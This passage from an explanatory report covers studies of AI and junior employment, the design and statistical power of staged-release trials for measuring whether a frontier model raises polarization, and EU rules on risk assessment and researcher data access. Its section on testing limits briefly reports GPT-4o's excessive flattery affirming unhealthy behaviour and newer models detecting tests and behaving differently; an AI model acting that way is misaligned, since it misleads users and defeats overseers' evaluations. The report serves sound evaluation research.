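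Evidence on individual employers should be stronger, but the findings from Denmark and the United States differ. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite an American study of résumés in which junior employment fell by 9% to 10% at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to other firms. That study counted firms as adopters if they advertised for staff to integrate AI, which picks out firms making large investments. The Danish study relied on workers' reports of whether their employer encouraged chatbot use. Using the same definition of adoption in both countries would show whether the different definitions explain the different findings.

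Even then, comparing adopters with other firms would miss some effects. If a bank replaces its outside call centre with a chatbot, the call centre loses jobs even though it hasn't adopted AI. Employers may also stop hiring juniors before adopting AI because they expect it to do the work soon.

### One specification for every country

To make the national results comparable, each team would need to make the same choices:

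1. Use all private-sector employees, month by month, with the same first and last month.
2. Apply one exposure score, translated through the international classification of occupations, with the same cut-offs everywhere. Ranking occupations separately in each country can put the same job in different groups.
3. Report ages 22–25 and 26–30 separately, and also group people by years since they left education, because countries differ in when careers start.
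4. Estimate the gap within employers and again from national totals, because jobs can move between firms.
5. Subtract the same estimate for workers aged 35 to 49, and report hires and departures as well as employment.
6. Backdate the event to every possible earlier month.

For country c, the within-employer effect in month t would be

d(c,t) = g(c, exposed, young, t) − g(c, exposed, older, t)

with g from the employer equation above. Researchers could then put the national estimates into the random-effects model used for repeated experiments, which separates real differences between countries from sampling error.

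Explaining those differences would take data from more than five countries. If researchers ranked the five by depth of adoption and again by size of the effect, each ranking could come out in 120 orders. If the two rankings matched except for one swap between countries next to each other in the order, the two-sided p-value would be 10/120, or 0.083, so only a perfect match would be significant at the 5% level. Researchers would have to run the same regression in most European Union countries before anyone could say whether adoption or hiring rules matter more.

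## Testing a frontier model for societal harm

The studies of young workers began after ChatGPT was widely available, so researchers had to look for unplanned differences in exposure. An evaluator who starts before a new frontier model is released could ask the company to create such differences deliberately, though this is far from current practice.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later evaluations, most of them by outsiders. It scores how much detail each gives on seven topics, including bias, privacy and carbon emissions, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the results). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from selection, since the team searched for outside studies of these topics, while a developer's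 report scored 0 for any topic it omitted. But developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact also became less detailed over time. One company employee told the researchers that evaluations often happen only if they help product adoption or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us".

Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, from the seven topics because those effects depend on how people use a model after release. A developer could therefore score 3 on all seven without publishing anything about whether its model polarizes people.

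*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann et al., 2025), a list of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, included polarization among the topics for field tests of AI in real use. It suggested starting with small, controlled tests and expanding gradually, as drug trials do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) still described research on AI's effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized".

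### Why tests before release cannot settle the question

Before release, developers give a model thousands of prompts and score its replies, which can reveal, for example, that it insults one party's voters. But a country's treatment effect is b(c) × E(c,t), and exposure, E, is zero everywhere before release. Developers also can't infer b, the effect per unit of exposure, from the replies, because it depends on what people do with them and on what the model replaces. A model with a partisan slant could still lower polarization if people consulted it instead of scrolling through a feed of angrier posts.

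Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, compare today's tests to clinical trials, which a city planner can't use to predict how a virus will spread through a particular school system. They want AI to also have something closer to epidemiology, and their forum is building large panels of people who use commercial systems for realistic tasks. These panels should better show how people use a model, but they can't show what happens across a whole country, where politicians and journalists use it too.

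Tests can also miss the behaviour they are meant to catch. According to Casper and Mindermann, OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 failed to identify excessive flattery in its GPT-4o model, which affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour. Some newer models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Testing before release is still useful for choosing which harms to look for afterwards.

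### One claim, from definition to result

Suppose a company is about to release a model in 20 countries where it already offers an older one, and critics say the new model will increase polarization. An evaluator could test this claim as follows.

1. Define the harm and the effect. "Polarization" becomes affective polarization among partisans, on the weighted 0-to-100 index. The counterfactual is the same country over the same six months with only the older model. The evaluator also states the smallest rise worth detecting, say 1 point, which is about a year of the American increase since 2000.
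2. Fix the outcome data and measure a baseline. Interviewers put the same questions, with the same list of parties, to the same people in every country at least twice before release. Two baseline surveys show how much each country moves without the new model.
3. Release in random order. The evaluator draws ten countries by lot to get the model at once, and the other ten wait six months. Elections and scandals are then equally likely in both groups. Choosing countries that speak different languages limits spillover. A company could also randomize regions of a large country, but people and posts cross regional borders more easily.
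4. Keep a holdout. In the ten early countries, a random few percent of users stay on the older model. Comparing them with other users gives the effect of a person's own use. Comparing the early with the late countries adds whatever reaches people through others, such as angrier speeches.
5. Register the analysis. Before release, the evaluator publishes the sample, the main outcome and the calculation. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, recommend this for trials of any AI system, because hunting for effects after seeing the data produces false discoveries. They also want researchers to register in advance how they will look for differences between groups.
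6. Add placebo outcomes. A chatbot can hardly change inflation within six months, but inflation can turn voters against a government. If prices happened to rise faster in the early countries, the lottery produced unlucky groups, and the evaluator should be more cautious about a rise in polarization.
7. Compare countries. The average change in the late countries is subtracted from the average change in the early ones. The holdouts give a separate estimate for each early country, and a random-effects model can then separate effect heterogeneity from sampling error.
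8. Report the smallest effect the design could detect, whatever the result.

### What 20 countries could detect

The power calculation for the last step starts with how much a country's index would change over six months for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose the changes from national causes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a variance of 2.25. A figure measured from the two baseline surveys would replace this assumption.

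Surveys add error. If partisans' scores have a standard deviation of 25 and interviewers question 1,000 different partisans each time, the sampling variance of the change is 2 × 25² ÷ 1,000 = 1.25. The total variance, V, is 3.5. With ten countries in each group, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(V × (1/10 + 1/10)) = √0.7 = 0.84 points

To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.96 standard errors. (The multiplier combines the two relevant values of the t distribution for 20 countries, 2.10 and 0.86.) The smallest detectable effect is therefore about 2.5 points. These are the results for some other designs:

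| Design, with half of the countries getting the model first | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 20 countries, 1,000 different partisans in each survey | 2.5 points |
| 20 countries, 5,000 different partisans in each survey | 2.1 points |
| 20 countries, the same 1,000 partisans each time (correlation between their answers 0.7) | 2.1 points |
| The same, if adjusting for election dates and earlier trends removes half the variance from national causes | 1.6 points |
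| 40 countries, 1,000 different partisans in each survey | 1.7 points |

Surveying more people soon stops helping, because most of the remaining variance comes from the countries themselves. None of these designs reliably detects the 1-point rise the evaluator wanted to find.

An effect of 2.5 points in six months would also be very large. Since 2000, polarization in the United States has risen by an average of less than half a point every six months. Because the 2.5 points are an average over all partisans, the model would have to raise polarization among its users by more than 7 points if a third of partisans used it and it affected nobody else.

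The holdout is more sensitive because it compares people within the same country. With 1,000 holdout users and 1,000 others in each early country, interviewed before and after, it could detect an effect of about 0.8 points if the effect is similar across countries. The 2020 trial's estimate for leaving Facebook, 0.031 standard deviations, is roughly the same size when converted to this scale. But the holdout misses any effects that reach people through others.

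A staged release would therefore be a good way to detect a sudden, large change in polarization, but it could easily miss a slow rise. It suits outcomes that respond quickly and vary little between countries, like the wording of petitions in the Change.org study. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten countries out of 20, so a permutation test could also reach much smaller p-values than in the petition study, which had only four countries.

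### What would get in the way

Election surveys come every few years, but companies replace models within months. Even if the evaluator pays for more frequent surveys, the model under test may be withdrawn halfway through the trial. One solution is to test a delay instead of a model, by giving the early countries every new version at once and the late countries each version six months later. The trial then measures only the effect of the six-month delay. Suppose every six months of access adds half a point of polarization. After two years, the early countries have gained 2 points and the late countries 1.5, so the trial measures a gap of half a point, which is a quarter of the harm in the early countries.

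People in countries still waiting for the model can also use rival models, as Australians did before Change.org's tool arrived there. Casper and Mindermann put models that anyone can download 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a close substitute might reach the late countries before the trial ends. The comparison would then show the effect of adding one company's model where many chatbots are already available. To learn how such models affect a society, a regulator would need several companies to hold back their models at the same time.

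Users also get around limits, as many Italians did during the ChatGPT ban and many Australian teenagers did after the age limit. If evasion halves the difference in use between early and late countries, it halves the measured effect, so an evaluator would need about four times as many countries to detect the effect.

Only the company can run the lottery or keep the holdout, and it also owns the records of who used what. Outside researchers have been losing access to social media data. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X, formerly Twitter, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts, a year later.

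If the model helps doctors or pupils, people in the ten countries that wait lose six months of that help without having agreed to it. But companies already release products later in some countries for commercial, legal or logistical reasons, so a lottery would sometimes replace an existing delay. Wilder and Zhou argue that researchers owe participants a well-designed study, and that trials too small to detect plausible effects may waste everyone's effort. By that standard, the delay in a 20-country trial would be hard to justify for measuring polarization alone, but easier to justify if the trial also measured loneliness, fraud, school results and employment.

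### What current rules require

The strongest legal duties so far come from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra obligations on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the Commission had designated as a very large online search engine, Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, these include negative effects on electoral processes and users' mental well-being.

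The law requires the company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" these risks, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. It doesn't require a counterfactual, and a careful written assessment without a comparison group could satisfy it. Independent auditors must check compliance every year, but companies choose their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). Companies also have little guidance on how to assess a service whose underlying model is frequently updated, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

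It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while most people experience ChatGPT through the chat. They argue that the chat could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If it doesn't, the assessment could leave out any polarizing effect of ordinary conversation.

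Article 40(4) of the DSA also gives researchers vetted by national regulators a right to access a company's internal data on systemic risks. Researchers had filed 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, regulators had still not approved any, according to Bruns's report from a conference, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

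One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and got its answer on 19 February 2026. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the team failed five of the seven criteria, partly because it had not proved its independence from commercial interests in enough detail. A wait that long would take up nearly four months of an evaluator's six-month trial.

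Article 40(12) gives researchers an enforceable right to access publicly accessible data. In a case against X, a Berlin court confirmed that researchers can sue in the country where they are based, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. This right is less useful for studying a chatbot than a social platform, because chatbot conversations are private.

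Neither article obliges a company to run an experiment. But companies constantly test changes on random groups of users for their own purposes, and Bruns reports that researchers have asked for the results. Applying for this data under Article 40(4) may be the quickest legal route to a holdout comparison. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but under the rules on EUR-Lex, researchers may also request tests that the catalogues don't list.

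The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four systemic risks, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories also have to look for other risks and monitor their models after release. Manipulation is the closest to polarization, but a model could polarize a country without manipulating anyone, for instance by making it easier for politicians to write angry posts. A company would then have to identify the risk of polarization itself.

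### How much proof to require

Casper and Mindermann discuss the evidence dilemma described in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by 33 governments. Early measures against a suspected harm may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can leave a society unprepared.

A simple rule helps clarify the disagreement. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, H the harm that a measure would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the measure, including lost benefits. Acting is worthwhile if p × H > C, or equivalently if p > C ÷ H. If the measure would prevent ten times as much harm as it costs, any probability above 10% is enough. The rule gives no special role to the 5% significance level that researchers use.

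The rule also counts against some early measures. H is only the harm that the measure prevents, so a ban that hardly anyone obeys has a small H no matter how dangerous the product is. Australia's age limit may turn out to be an example. Nobody knows p and H precisely, so people who dislike a technology can choose figures that justify restricting it.

A trial can improve the estimate of p, but a weak one barely changes it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model raises polarization by 1 point, and otherwise has no effect. The simplest 20-country design would detect a 1-point effect only about 20% of the time. If the trial finds nothing significant, the probability of harm becomes

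(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.17

The estimated probability of harm has fallen from 20% to 17%, which is still above the 10% threshold. A null result from a trial with 80% power would have lowered it to 5%, and the regulator could reasonably have dropped the restriction. A company that presented the first result as evidence of safety would make the same mistake as people who treated the twelve polarization trends as proof that the internet is harmless.

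This design is so weak that the result depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. If critics must show harm before a government acts, they will fail about four times in five when a model really adds 1 point. If the company must instead show that the rise is below 1 point before it can release the model everywhere, it will fail about four times in five even when the model is completely harmless. Neither rule is sensible until the trial can tell these two models apart, which requires more countries, longer delays or a less noisy outcome.

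Waiting also makes harm harder to measure. Once a company has released a model everywhere, no late-release countries remain for comparison, and evaluators have to rely on differences in use, which are confounded. A staged release is less burdensome than a ban and preserves the comparison, so the p × H rule justifies it at a lower probability of harm. A regulator could require one for a model it only suspects of causing harm, and reserve longer restrictions for cases where the staged release or the holdouts provide evidence of it.
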